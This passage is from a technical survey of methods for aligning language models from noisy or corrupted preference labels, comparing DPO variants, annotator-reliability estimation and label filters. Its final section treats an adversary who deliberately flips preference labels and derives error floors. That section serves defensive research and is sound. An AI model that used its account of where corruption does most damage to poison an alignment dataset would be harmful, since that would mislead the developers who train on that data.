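Repeated labels solve this problem only if enough of them disagree. The rDPO loss on a pair has a finite minimum when the share of labels for A lies strictly between ε and 1 − ε, here between 20% and 80%. If ten people label the example pair, there is about a 50% chance that at least eight choose A, which puts the minimum at infinity. Preference datasets usually contain one label per pair, so rDPO has to rely on features that many pairs share, a limit on the parameters, or early stopping. Shared features are a weaker safeguard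 in a large language model because it can memorise individual labels.

The noisy-label likelihood and DPO losses also keep falling as the difference on a pair with one label grows, but they level off, so further training has less and less effect. The cDPO loss on such a pair reaches its minimum at a finite difference, log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Its smoothing may therefore help limit memorisation, although it does not correct for flips.

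The next table shows how strongly one label influences training at ε = 0.2. Each entry is the rate at which the loss falls as z increases. A negative z means the model disagrees with the label.

| Loss | Model contradicts the label (z = −3) | Model is neutral (z = 0) | Model agrees (z = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| cDPO | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Noisy-label likelihood | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
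| rDPO | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Sigmoid loss | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that when a label is flipped, rDPO moves the policy further in the wrong direction than DPO does. They argue that it still makes faster progress on average because most labels are intact. But random flips also make the rDPO loss vary a lot. For a given faithful label, its standard deviation is √(ε(1 − ε)) · |z| / (1 − 2ε), which is 0.67|z| at ε = 0.2 and 2.4|z| at ε = 0.4.

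An incorrect ε also makes rDPO converge to the wrong z. If the true flip rate is 0.2 and the learner uses ε′ instead, z satisfies σ(z) = (0.74 − ε′)/(1 − 2ε′) on the example pair.

| Flip rate the learner uses | Learned difference (true value 2.20) |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 1.05 |
| 0.10 | 1.39 |
| 0.16 | 1.76 |
| 0.20 | 2.20 |
| 0.24 | 3.22 |
| 0.26 or more | no finite value |

The values 0.16 and 0.24 are the ends of the margin of error from 400 known-answer labels. Overestimating ε is more dangerous than underestimating it, because a low estimate leaves some shrinkage, while a high one exaggerates differences and can remove the minimum, first on the clearest pairs. The noisy-label likelihood has the same minimum for each ε′ below 0.26, and above that its loss still levels off. A value towards the lower end of the range is therefore safer when the estimate is uncertain.

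### Symmetric losses preserve the ranking without knowing ε

In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study losses that do not require an estimate of ε. A loss L is symmetric if

L(z) + L(−z) = K

for every z, where K is a constant. The sigmoid loss has this property with K = 1. So does the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 at z = −1 to 0 at z = 1 and is flat elsewhere. The DPO loss is not symmetric, because ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) grows with the size of z.

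With a symmetric loss, the average over random flips is

(1 − ε)L(z) + εL(−z) = (1 − ε)L(z) + ε(K − L(z)) = (1 − 2ε)L(z) + εK.

For any ε below one half, flips therefore multiply the average loss of every reward function by the same positive factor and add the same constant. The reward function with the lowest average loss on faithful labels still has the lowest when labels are flipped at random.

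Nishimori and colleagues prove that this function ranks the outputs correctly if the better output wins more than half of all faithful comparisons, every pair of outputs can occur in the data, and the reward function can take any form. The guarantee does not apply to the accuracy example, because its data never contain a pair that differs in both accuracy and clarity. They also prove that a policy trained with a KL penalty on a reward that ranks outputs correctly earns more latent reward than the reference model, unless all outputs are equally good.

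That guarantee is much weaker than a bound on the suboptimality gap. Suppose three outputs have true rewards of 0, 1 and 100, the reference model produces each a third of the time, and the learned rewards are 0, 1 and 1.01. The learned ranking is right, but with β = 1 the trained policy's average true reward is only 42.9, compared with 33.7 for the reference model and 100 for the best output. The guarantee also assumes unlimited data and gives no rate at which the error shrinks.

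Nishimori and colleagues extend their result to errors that are more common in one direction, such as those of an annotator who favours GPT-4 over an older model whatever the quality. The extension works if the two outputs appear in random order and the errors depend only on position, because the two error rates then average out to a single ε. It fails in the GPT-4 example because those errors depend on which model wrote the output. Suppose 60% of faithful judgements favour the older model's answer, but 40% of those are recorded as votes for GPT-4, with no errors the other way. GPT-4 then wins 40% + 24% = 64% of recorded comparisons, and a symmetric loss will rank it first.

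In their test on images of handwritten digits, the sigmoid loss gave higher accuracy than the logistic loss that DPO also uses, a practical benefit that the theorem does not explain. The reward was the digit itself, labels followed the Bradley-Terry model before any were flipped, and each network trained for 100 passes over 10,000 pairs. Without flips, the network trained with the logistic loss picked the larger digit in 89.8% of new pairs, and the one trained with the sigmoid loss did so in 91.2%. These accuracies fell to 73.9% and 85.6% with 20% of labels flipped, and to 58.3% and 68.8% with 40% flipped.

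Shrinkage alone would hardly have changed the order of the digits, so the likely cause is that the network memorised flipped labels. The sigmoid loss makes such memorisation less likely because it gives a label little weight when the model's prediction is strongly opposed to it. The noisy-label likelihood does the same, but the experiment did not include it.

### What happened in experiments

Published comparisons differ on how much rDPO helps. In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested rDPO on safety data along with their own method, which partly reverses labels that the model strongly contradicts and limits the influence of the largest losses. The table lists their results with those of the other studies. The first two rows give average reward, with a maximum of about 1, and the others give win rates in percent, so numbers are comparable only within a row.

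| Study and task | Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Another method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, film reviews | 40% | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.90 (SLiC, a hinge loss) |
| The same task with a separate reward model | 40% | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 | – |
| Nishimori and colleagues, Anthropic HH | 40% | 79.6 | 79.7 | 79.7 | 82.1 (sigmoid loss) |
| Nishimori and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 40% | 55.5 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 60.7 (sigmoid loss) |
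| Liu, Yang and colleagues, safety, Pythia-2.8B | 30% | 41.8 | 42.7 | 43.0 | 55.1 (CompassDPO) |
| The same task with a larger model, Llama-3-8B | none added | 69.2 | 59.5 | 82.1 | 84.0 (CompassDPO) |

The film-review experiment suited rDPO unusually well. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-2 Large complete reviews from the IMDb website and used a sentiment classifier as the latent reward. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and always labelled the more positive review as better before flipping 40% of the labels. The faithful win rate was therefore 100% on every pair, and the true log-odds were infinite, so a loss that keeps increasing the difference does no harm here. They also graded the results with the same classifier, so the policy only had to learn to write as positively as possible.

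Training was also aggressive, with a learning rate of 0.001 for 1,000 steps. DPO's average reward was 0.93 after 200 steps, fell to 0.72 after 400 and then settled at 0.88. rDPO's stayed at 0.99 throughout. DPO's early score suggests that the model had learned the right signal and lost some of it with further training.

Nishimori and colleagues found that rDPO did no better than DPO, even though they gave it the true rate of the added flips. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 20,000 pairs for one pass through the data, with a learning rate of 0.000005. Their data came from Anthropic HH, which contains people's choices between two assistant replies, and UltraFeedback, which contains choices based on GPT-4's ratings. Another language model judged whether each trained model's response was more helpful than a reference response.

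One reason may be that the losses differ very little early in training. DPO training starts at z = 0, where all five losses change the policy in the same direction and differ only in strength. Many common optimisers largely cancel a constant difference in strength. With a low learning rate and a single pass, z may stay small enough that shrinkage and its correction hardly matter. Corrections also cannot restore lost information. At a flip rate of 40%, 20,000 labels carry only about as much information for deciding close pairs as 800 faithful ones.

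There is also some doubt about which loss the experiment tested. The rDPO formula in the paper's appendix adds the loss for the opposite label instead of subtracting it, making it a rescaled cDPO. The printed cDPO formula swaps its two weights and would train the model to prefer the worse answer, so it must be a misprint, given cDPO's good results. The rDPO formula may be a misprint too, especially since the proofs in the same paper use the correct sign. But if the code used the printed rDPO formula, the experiment did not test rDPO.

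The sigmoid loss has some lead over DPO even without added flips. On Anthropic HH, it beat DPO by 1.3 points without added flips and by 2.5 points with 40% flips. On UltraFeedback, the lead grew from 3.0 to 5.2 points. This growth measures robustness to flips better than the full lead does, though errors already in the original labels may explain some of the initial lead. The ten random seeds affected only how the models generated responses, so the reported standard deviations of 1 to 2 points do not include differences between training runs.

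The safety experiment shows more clearly why results without flips matter. Liu, Yang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on about 27,000 pairs and measured how often a judge found the model's response safer than the dataset's preferred one. CompassDPO's win rate fell from 59.9% without added flips to 55.1% with 30% flips. DPO's fell half as much, from 44.2% to 41.8%. CompassDPO was far better at every flip rate, but its win rate was not more stable. At 30% flips, rDPO led DPO by 1.1 points, about what chance differences among the 3,000 test cases could produce.

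In the same study, rDPO did much better on larger models without added flips, beating DPO by 7 to 13 points on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. cDPO trailed DPO by 1 to 10 points. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues found the same ranking on unaltered dialogue data, where they chose ε = 0.1 for rDPO by trying several values. With Llama-2-7B, rDPO improved on the starting model's win rate by 51%, DPO by 46% and cDPO by 39%.

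Errors in the original labels could explain this order, but so could the linear terms in the two losses. rDPO keeps widening differences after DPO has almost stopped changing them, and cDPO limits them. Liu, Yang and colleagues trained for one pass at a learning rate of 0.0000005, which may have left DPO undertrained. Under those conditions, a loss that moves the policy further would have an advantage even if every label were correct. They also do not report the ε they used for rDPO. Separating the two explanations would require tuning β, the learning rate and the length of training separately for each loss, but these three studies largely used the same settings for DPO, cDPO and rDPO.

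## Find out which labels and which annotators are unreliable

The losses compared so far use one flip rate for every label, but errors often cluster in a few annotators or in certain kinds of pairs. A learner that can locate these errors learns more from the same data. Locating them is hard because the learner has to judge the labels against a reward that it is learning from those same labels.

### What it is worth to know who answered

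Suppose three annotators pick the better of two outputs, A and B, 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. If they err independently, and A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone votes, each vote should have a weight of log(accuracy/(1 − accuracy)), which gives 2.20, 0 and −1.39. If the first annotator votes for A and the other two vote for B, B wins the majority vote. But the weighted evidence for A is 2.20 − 0 + 1.39, or about 3.6, so the probability that A is better is σ(3.6), or about 97%.

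The third annotator's vote for B counts in favour of A because they are usually wrong. An annotator who is right 20% of the time is as informative as one who is right 80%, while one who guesses adds no information. Over many pairs, the majority would be right 55% of the time and the weighted verdict 90%. The weighted verdict always matches the first annotator's vote here, and the third annotator's vote only changes how certain the verdict is. If the first and third annotators both vote for A, the probability of A falls to 69%.

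Knowing who gave each label also reduces the number of labels needed. On close pairs, a label from annotator j is worth s_j² faithful labels if the learner is given s_j = 1 − 2ε_j for each annotator. If it is given only the average of s, a label is worth the square of that average. In the running example with ten annotators, the average of s² is 0.8 and the square of the average is 0.36, so the labels are again worth 8,000 faithful labels with annotator names and 3,600 without. The difference of 0.44 per label is the variance of s between annotators, so names help only if s differs between annotators.

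### Working out reliability without an answer key

Agreement between annotators reveals their reliability even if nobody knows the right answers. On clear pairs, two people who err independently agree with probability (1 + s_j·s_k)/2. Add a fourth annotator who is right 70% of the time. The first and third then agree on 26% of pairs, the first and fourth on 66%, and the third and fourth on 38%. Doubling each rate and subtracting one gives the products of their signal factors: −0.48, 0.32 and −0.24. Hence

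s₁² = (−0.48 × 0.32) / (−0.24) = 0.64,

and s₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8. The calculation needs three annotators who do better or worse than chance. The original trio would not be enough, because every product that involves the guesser is zero.

With more annotators and few shared pairs, the usual tool is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two estimates. Dawid and Skene used it in 1979 to infer true answers and each annotator's error rates together, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) recounts. *RE-PO* (2025) applies it to language models. If the current policy gives the recorded preference a probability p, and the annotator's reliability is η, then the first step computes the probability that the label is right:

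pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

The second step sets each annotator's reliability to the average of these probabilities over all their labels and trains the policy again with the new values. The first step can wrongly discount a reliable annotator's labels when the policy hasn't finished training. If the policy gives a label a probability of 10%, and the annotator is right 90% of the time, the formula gives the label only a 50% chance of being correct.

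*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a confusion matrix for each annotator, a table of how often they give each possible answer for each true answer. The matrix includes ties as an answer, so hard comparisons need not count against the people who labelled them. The method then averages the entries for correct answers into one reliability score per annotator. The matrix can show that someone consistently reverses answers, but the score only ranks that person low. The method also drops comparisons it predicts are ties, which removes some of the best evidence about the sizes of small differences.

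*Users as Annotators* gets its evidence about a user's reliability from how the comparison between two language models is set up, rather than from agreement with a learned model.

### Estimating rewards and reliability together

Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues introduced in 2013, gives each annotator a flip rate of their own. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, point out that it needs questions with known answers to set its starting values. Their own method, BoRaEM, does without these and uses a different model:

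P(annotator j prefers A to B) = σ(β_j · (r(A) − r(B))), with β_j between −1 and 1.

An annotator with β = 1 is faithful, one with β = 0 guesses, and one with β = −1 reverses every answer. The two models differ for annotators between these values. An annotator with β = 0.5 almost never errs on a very clear pair, while one with a flip rate of 0.2 errs on a fifth of them. No single β fits the second annotator, who errs as often as someone with β = 0.57 on pairs with a reward difference of 1, but as often as someone with β = 0.27 on pairs with a difference of 5.

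BoRaEM alternates between updating each β with the rewards fixed and updating the rewards with every β fixed. Suppose an annotator agrees with the current rewards on seven of ten pairs, and the two rewards in each pair differ by 1. β starts at zero, moves to 0.80, then to 0.84, and settles at 0.85, where σ(0.85) = 70%. If the annotator had agreed on three pairs instead, β would have settled at −0.85.

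Shejole and colleagues prove that the fit to the data never gets worse from one round to the next and that the estimates approach a stationary point, which need not be the best explanation. They also prove that each round's inner problem has no badly misleading local solutions, but this proof requires severe conditions. Rewards must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so that no output wins more than 55% of faithful comparisons, and the number of comparisons must grow with the number of annotators times the number of items. In their larger dataset, 4,091 people compared the ages of 9,150 faces, which gives a product of about 37 million, but there are only 250,249 comparisons.

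BoRaEM gained little on these real labels. It ordered 79.21% of face pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for the plain Bradley-Terry model. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, it scored 69.59%, the plain model 68.04% and Crowd-BT 70.02%. The gain was limited because the collectors of the face data had already removed people who failed test questions, and because the average annotator gave only 61 labels in one dataset and 19 in the other. Even on clear pairs with known answers, 19 labels can estimate an annotator's 20% error rate only to within 18 percentage points.

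Shejole and colleagues then added simulated annotators who guessed, always chose the same side, or reversed their answers, until these made up 44% of the pool. The plain model's ranking of the faces got much worse, while BoRaEM and similar methods still ranked them better. Estimating reliability is therefore most useful when nobody has screened the annotators and each of them has labelled many pairs.

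### Two explanations that are mirror images

In the agreement example, s₁ could be 0.8 or −0.8. The second value makes the third annotator reliable, with s₃ = 0.6, and the fourth misleading, with s₄ = −0.4. It fits every agreement rate as well as the first. As with a single flip rate, changing the sign of every reward and every reliability leaves all the probabilities the same:

β_j · (r(A) − r(B)) = (−β_j) · (−r(A) + r(B)).

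The same labels can mean either that the true reward is r and most annotators are right, or that the true reward is −r and most annotators are wrong. Collecting more labels cannot show which explanation is correct, and neither can fixing the average and spread of the rewards. A system that uses the wrong explanation will optimize for the worst outputs.

The likelihood alone does not determine which annotators are faithful and which reverse their labels, so another assumption is needed. The usual one is that faithful labels outnumber reversed ones. Guessers don't count on either side, so two faithful annotators, two guessers and one reverser meet this condition if all label equally often. Knowing that one particular annotator does better than chance would also be enough.

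Using pairs with known answers is safer, and a few are enough. If the learned reward ranks nine in ten new pairs correctly, its mirror image ranks nine in ten wrongly, so choosing whichever of the two agrees with most of five known pairs gives the right one 99% of the time. A developer could also forbid negative reliabilities, but the learner could then only ignore the labels of an annotator who reverses them, rather than learn from them.

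### Signed trust: follow, ignore or invert

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) applies the same signed model to simulated robots, with a neural network as the reward. Training adjusts the network together with a trust value α for each expert. α rises when the expert's labels agree with the current reward differences and falls below zero when they oppose them, which inverts the expert's labels. If an expert is guessing, training on average pushes α back towards zero.

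These updates depend on the reward already pointing in the right direction. Hosseini and colleagues therefore start with a network that gives every clip the same reward, and they trust every expert equally. The first update is then an ordinary fit to all labels, and the larger group of experts who agree determines its direction. They compared this with a network with large, random initial rewards, using four simulated experts and 200 runs per group. A run counted as correct if the learned reward correlated above 0.5 with the true one.

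| Experts | Correct runs, starting from equal rewards | Correct runs, starting from large random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 faithful, 1 guessing | 100% | 18% |
| 3 faithful, 1 reversing | 100% | 36% |
| 1 faithful, 3 reversing | 0% | 62.5% |

With a random start, the first trust values depend on how well each expert agrees with an arbitrary reward, and later updates reinforce them. This explains why the majority loses influence, but not why the share of correct runs falls so far below one half in the first two rows. With ten experts and equal initial rewards, about 99% of runs were correct whenever faithful experts outnumbered reversers. Runs were close to chance when the two groups were equal in size and went wrong when reversers were in the majority.

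Inverting labels works only for annotators who reverse their answers consistently. When an expert reversed answers at random a quarter or half of the time, trust in that expert settled near zero or slightly above it, as the signal factors of 0.5 and 0 would suggest.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that the exact choice probabilities of every expert determine the rewards and trust values up to a shift, a scale and the sign. The theorem assumes that chains of comparisons link all the clips and that chains of shared pairs, which more than one expert judged, link all the experts. It does not cover their robot experiments, where each expert judged separate pairs and only the shared network connected the experts.

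Signed trust nevertheless did well in a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole and one of four experts reversed every preference. It reached about 85% success, compared with 100% when training on the true reward. PEBBLE, the underlying algorithm without trust values, stayed near zero, and the filter RIME reached about half of signed trust's final rate. When the fourth expert guessed instead, all methods learned and the differences between them were smaller.

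A reverser was sometimes more useful than a guesser. On a walking task with 500 comparisons, two faithful experts, two guessers and one reverser led to a score of 533. Replacing the reverser with a third guesser lowered the score to 263. The advantage appeared in three of four such pairings and had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. The experts were all simulated, and each behaved the same way on every pair, which is the case that one trust value per person describes best.

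### A separate weight for each comparison

If the data do not record who answered, a learner can try to estimate the reliability of each label separately. Luo and colleagues give comparison i a reliability weight w_i between 0 and 1, which amounts to using the noisy-label likelihood with a separate flip rate of 1 − w_i for each label. A weight of 1 keeps the label, 1/2 discards it and 0 reverses it. Since there are as many weights as labels, the model could fit any dataset by reversing the labels that disagreed with it. To prevent this, they add a penalty that is zero at a weight of 1 and grows as the weight falls, but levels off so that a complete reversal remains possible. The penalty also favours the explanation that reverses fewer labels, which gives the learned reward the correct sign if most labels are right.

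The method, RW-DPO, first trains a model with ordinary DPO and measures how strongly that model contradicts each label, relative to the typical spread. It lowers the weights of labels beyond a cut-off, then retrains and repeats the process. With the settings for the language-model experiment, a label that the model contradicts by two robust standard deviations gets a weight of 0.66 in the first round. This corresponds to a signal factor of 0.32, so the label still trains the model towards the recorded preference, but less strongly.

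A single label gives limited evidence about whether it was flipped. Luo and colleagues prove that if flipped and faithful labels are equally likely, even someone who knows the true rewards will misclassify a label with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the reward difference. This probability is 27% when the difference is 1. Finding every flip among n labels requires reward differences of about log n, or 9.2 for 10,000 labels. The next table applies the same reasoning to a flip rate of 0.2.

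| Reward difference | Labels that favour the worse output | Share of those labels that are flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 23% | 83% |
| 5 | 20% | 97% |

Even if the model is perfect, most labels that contradict it on the closest of these pairs are faithful. Discarding them would leave only votes for the better output and make a small difference look large. When this happens, the share of labels flagged is well above the measured error rate, and the flagged labels are concentrated on close pairs.

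Luo and colleagues also prove that their method finds the direction of the reward weights and the detectable flips even if a fixed share of labels is wrong. The theorem assumes linear rewards, differences that grow faster than log n, and a first DPO fit that already points in nearly the right direction. The last assumption can fail when the chance of a flip depends on the pair, even if only a minority of labels are flipped. The method then stays near the misleading first fit. The theorem does not cover the settings of the language-model experiment.

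In simulations with a known flip rate between 10% and 40%, RW-DPO's error in the reward weights was 38.1% of their true length, compared with 63.2% for DPO and 38.5% for the noisy-label likelihood with a single rate. RW-DPO's separate weights can help little when flips are random, but its advantage over the single-rate likelihood was no larger when flips depended on a feature of the pair (52.6% and 53.0%). Separate weights helped more when there were no flips, reducing the error from 31.1% to 17.8%. All methods were tuned on clean data, which a developer might not have. When flips occurred only on very clear pairs, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flipped labels and fewer than 1% of the correct ones.

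Flipped labels were much harder to find with a real language model. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons and flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped labels and 11% to 13% of the others, so at least half of the labels it flagged had not been flipped. Even so, its answers beat those of DPO trained on the unflipped labels 53% to 55% of the time. DPO trained on the flipped labels had a win rate against the same baseline that fell from 46% to 35% as the flip rate rose.

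Much of RW-DPO's gain may come from softening labels that the model strongly contradicts, whether or not those labels are wrong, rather than from finding the flips. RW-DPO won 52.8% of contests when no flips were added. The same explanation may apply to PLC-DPO, a rival method that Cho and colleagues published in 2026, which mixes each label with its reversal. Its corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than chance, yet its average win rate was 54.0%, compared with 54.1% for RW-DPO.

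### Predicting errors from the pair

A learner can also look for patterns in the errors. FA-DPO, the method of Xu and colleagues, uses logistic regression to predict each pair's flip rate from the features described earlier, such as length, and alternates between updating this flip model and the policy. If the estimated rate exceeds one half, training pushes the policy towards the answer marked as worse.

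Xu and colleagues prove that the flip model converges quickly if the policy is correct, but the policy is correct in the limit only if the flip model is. Neither result applies at the start of training, when both the policy and the flip model are wrong. The method therefore begins by fitting the flip model to what the policy has learned early in training. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, this warm-up raised accuracy on clean pairs from 85.0% to 98.6%.

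The main experiments flipped labels using a simulated flip model with the same kinds of features, but FA-DPO was given only the lengths. On UltraFeedback, a one-billion-parameter model trained with FA-DPO ranked 73.1% of clean test pairs correctly when no flips were added and 70.8% when 40% of the training labels were flipped. With DPO, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 51.9%. For Llama-3.1-8B with 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 78.9% with FA-DPO and 65.0% with DPO.

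These flips were unusually easy to predict. Xu and colleagues reversed every label whose simulated flip probability exceeded 0.8 and left the rest alone, so a learner that found the rule could reverse the flipped labels again and lose almost nothing. If people instead erred on 40% of long pairs at random, even a perfect flip model could only assign every long pair a flip probability of 0.4, and a label with that probability is worth 4% of a faithful one. The gains in generated answers were also less consistent. With 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO beat the starting model 69.8% of the time, compared with 64.4% for DPO, but DPO's win rate was lower, at 56.4%, when only 20% were flipped.

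### Filters that drop implausible labels

The simplest approach is to discard labels to which the current model assigns a low probability. This assumes that the model learns the general pattern before it memorises errors. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of RIME for fixed datasets, in which three small networks predict each label. The filter temporarily reverses labels whose predicted probability is below about 0.1%, and leaves out others that do not meet a moving threshold of trust.

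When Yuan and colleagues added random flips to crowdsourced labels for simulated walking and running, the filter reduced the drop in performance. With an extra 30% of labels flipped, the average score fell from 67.3 to 59.8 with the filter, and from 77.4 to 57.0 with a stronger network that had no filter. But without added flips, the filter did worse than a plain reward model on three of five robot-arm tasks.

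Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the filter discarding informative labels on ambiguous pairs. The explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the scores without checking which discarded labels were correct. The three drops were also only about 2.5 percentage points each, no larger than the variation between the filter's training runs.

A filter can also lock in an early mistake. Suppose two answers differ only in length and 73% of faithful votes favour the shorter one, but after a few batches the model gives the longer one a 90% chance of winning. A filter that drops every label with a predicted probability below 20% removes all the votes for the shorter answer. The remaining 27% all favour the longer one, so the next round of training raises its predicted chance of winning further, and the model appears to fit the retained labels perfectly.

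You therefore can't detect the problem from how well the model fits the retained labels. Two better warning signs are that most discarded labels share a feature, such as favoring the shorter answer, and that training runs with different random starting values discard different labels. A direct check is to have other people label a random sample of the discarded pairs without seeing the original labels. Starting the filter later helps if the model's early mistake came from having too few labels, but not if errors tied to length misled it from the beginning.

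### When a minority is inverted

Every method in this section looks for labels that don't fit a shared reward, but people with different values also produce such labels. Suppose seven of ten annotators prefer concise answers with a reward difference of 1, and the other three prefer detailed answers just as strongly. If all ten label equally often, the concise answer wins 59% of comparisons, and a plain Bradley-Terry model learns a difference of 0.37 in its favour, close to the group's average of 0.4. Signed trust gives the three who prefer detailed answers negative trust, which inverts their labels. It then learns a difference of 1, as if all ten annotators had preferred concise answers.

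The trust value doesn't show whether a person misread the instruction or wants something different. If someone has strongly negative trust but passes checks that don't depend on personal values, they probably disagree with the majority, and inverting their labels would misrepresent their preferences.

Yuan and colleagues' method, PrefMoE, learns four reward functions and mixes them in proportions that depend only on the clip. On the walking and running tasks, using four functions instead of one raised the average score from 77.4 to 84.3. PrefMoE's score barely changed when the labels came from 100 annotators instead of 10, while the filter's score fell. But the proportions don't depend on the annotator, so PrefMoE assigns a clip the same reward for two people who judge it by opposite standards.

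## Limit the damage when the wrong labels are chosen to mislead

Suppose the better of two outputs wins 55% of faithful comparisons. If random errors flip 10% of the labels, its recorded win rate falls to 54%, and enough labels will still show that it is better. If an adversary instead flips 10% of the labels, all of them votes for the better output, its recorded win rate falls to 45%. Collecting more data does not help, because the data look the same as if the other output were better and nobody had interfered. Correcting for random flips makes the error worse. With an assumed flip rate of ε = 0.1, rDPO would adjust the 45% to 44%.

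### An error floor that more data cannot remove

If an adversary may change a share η of the labels on a pair, a recorded win rate q could come from any faithful rate between q − η and q + η. With η = 0.1, an even split could hide a faithful rate of 60% or one of 40%. These rates correspond to reward differences of 0.41 and −0.41. Whichever output the learner picks, it loses 0.41 in one of the two cases, and if it picks at random it loses at least half of that on average in one of them. For any learning rule, the expected suboptimality gap in the worse case is therefore at least

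½ · log((1/2 + η)/(1/2 − η)) ≈ 2η,

apart from sampling variation that vanishes as the number of labels grows. This is an error floor, and it rises in proportion to η.

The size of a large difference is even less certain. A recorded rate of 90% could come from a faithful rate of 80%, which means a difference of 1.39, or from one of 100%, which means an unbounded difference. Only an assumption about the range of rewards rules out the extreme values.

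The floor is higher for features that few comparisons test, because the adversary can concentrate on those comparisons. Suppose a share c of the comparisons are between responses of different lengths. If c is 2η or less, the adversary can alter at least half of the labels on those comparisons, which is enough to turn a unanimous vote into an even split. The learner may then be unable to tell from the data whether length is good or bad.

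### Dropping the least likely labels

No method can reduce the damage below the floor, but some methods let an adversary do much more damage than that minimum. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026) give algorithms that provably limit the damage. They call their model Huber contamination, but it is the adversarial model described earlier. The attacker may alter the compared outputs as well as the labels.

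The algorithm for well-covered data splits the dataset into three parts and works in three steps:

1. From one part, it estimates how much the feature differences x vary in each direction, using a method that a few extreme records cannot distort. It rescales the features in the second part so that they vary about equally in every direction, and filters out outliers.
2. It fits the reward weights to the second part by trimmed maximum likelihood, which looks for the weights that best explain some 1 − η of the labels and ignores the rest.
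3. It passes the learned reward and the third part to an existing reinforcement learning algorithm that tolerates corrupted data.

Finding the best subset directly is hard, so the second step alternates between dropping the fraction η of labels that are least likely under the current weights and refitting the weights to the rest. It stops when the improvement is below η².

Suppose people compare ten pairs of answers that differ only in accuracy. In six pairs the accuracy difference is 1, and five of the six labels favour the more accurate answer. In the other four the difference is 2, and people always chose the more accurate answer, but an adversary then flipped two of those labels. Maximum likelihood gives accuracy a weight of 1.86 on the original labels and only 0.38 on the altered ones.

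The trimming starts from a weight of 0, which gives every label a probability of 50%, so the choice of which two to drop is arbitrary. Suppose it first drops two correct labels with a difference of 1. Fitting the other eight gives a weight of 0.20. All ten labels are candidates for removal again in the second round, and the two altered ones are now the least likely.

| Difference in favour of the answer marked as better | Labels | Probability after round 1 (weight 0.20) | Probability after round 2 (weight 1.76) |
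|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 2 | 60% | 97% |
| +1 | 5 | 55% | 85% |
| −1 | 1 | 45% | 15% |
| −2 (altered) | 2 | 40% | 3% |

Dropping the altered labels raises the weight to 1.76, close to the 1.86 from the original data. A further round would drop the same two labels, so the procedure stops.

Trimming works here because the honest labels still determine the sign of the first fit. If the adversary had flipped all four labels with a difference of 2, a fit to all ten would give accuracy a negative weight, and trimming would preserve that mistake, as with the filters discussed earlier. Mandal and colleagues' theorem excludes such cases by requiring that the data cover every direction well relative to η.

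### What the bounds require of the data

When the data cover less, the trimmed fit may be far from the true weights, so Mandal and colleagues add the pessimism described earlier. They build a confidence set of weights wide enough to allow for corrupted labels. They then search this set for the reward under which the best policy gains least over a reference policy, and use that policy.

They prove three bounds. In the table, H is the number of steps in a task (1 for a single answer to a prompt), d is the number of features, and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the allowed rewards. The table omits constants and most logarithmic factors, and n must be large enough for the terms in η to dominate.

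| Coverage condition | Bound on the suboptimality gap | How much the bound falls if η falls from 0.1 to 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: feature differences vary by at least ω in every direction | (H³ + √(Hd)) · (η/ω) · e^(2L + √log(1/(2δη))) | about 40 times (δ = 0.05) |
| Relative: in every direction, the best policy needs at most ρ times the variation in the data | H²d√(ρη)/γ + H^(5/4)d^(3/4)(ρη)^(1/4) | 3 to 10 times |
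| Relative, plus a limit ν on a related ratio for the best policy's average features | νH²d^(3/2)√η/γ | 10 times |

L is the largest length of any output's feature list, and ω is in units of L in the theorem. The exponential factor in the uniform bound grows more slowly than any power of 1/η, so the bound is nearly proportional to η.

Uniform coverage gives this result because every direction has enough unaltered records to limit the effect of the altered ones. After filtering, a share η of the records can pull the fit away from the true weights with a force roughly proportional to η. The unaltered records pull it back with a force proportional to ω times the distance from the true weights. The two forces balance at a distance of about η/ω.

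Under relative coverage, the proof can only show that the learned reward fits the labels about as well as the true one, with a likelihood gap proportional to η. Near its maximum, the likelihood falls with the square of the error in the reward differences, so this gap allows an error proportional to √η.

The following example shows that a better proof could not remove this square root. Suppose 4% of the pairs differ in length by 1 unit and the rest do not differ in length at all. In use, the system can always choose an answer that is 0.2 units longer. Length then varies about as much in use as in the data, since 0.2² = 0.04, so relative coverage holds. An adversary with η = 0.02 can alter half of the informative pairs, making it impossible to tell from the labels whether length is good or bad. The policy may then lose 0.2 times the weight on length at every choice, and 0.2 is ten times η.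 Repeating the construction with η a hundred times smaller reduces the loss only tenfold.

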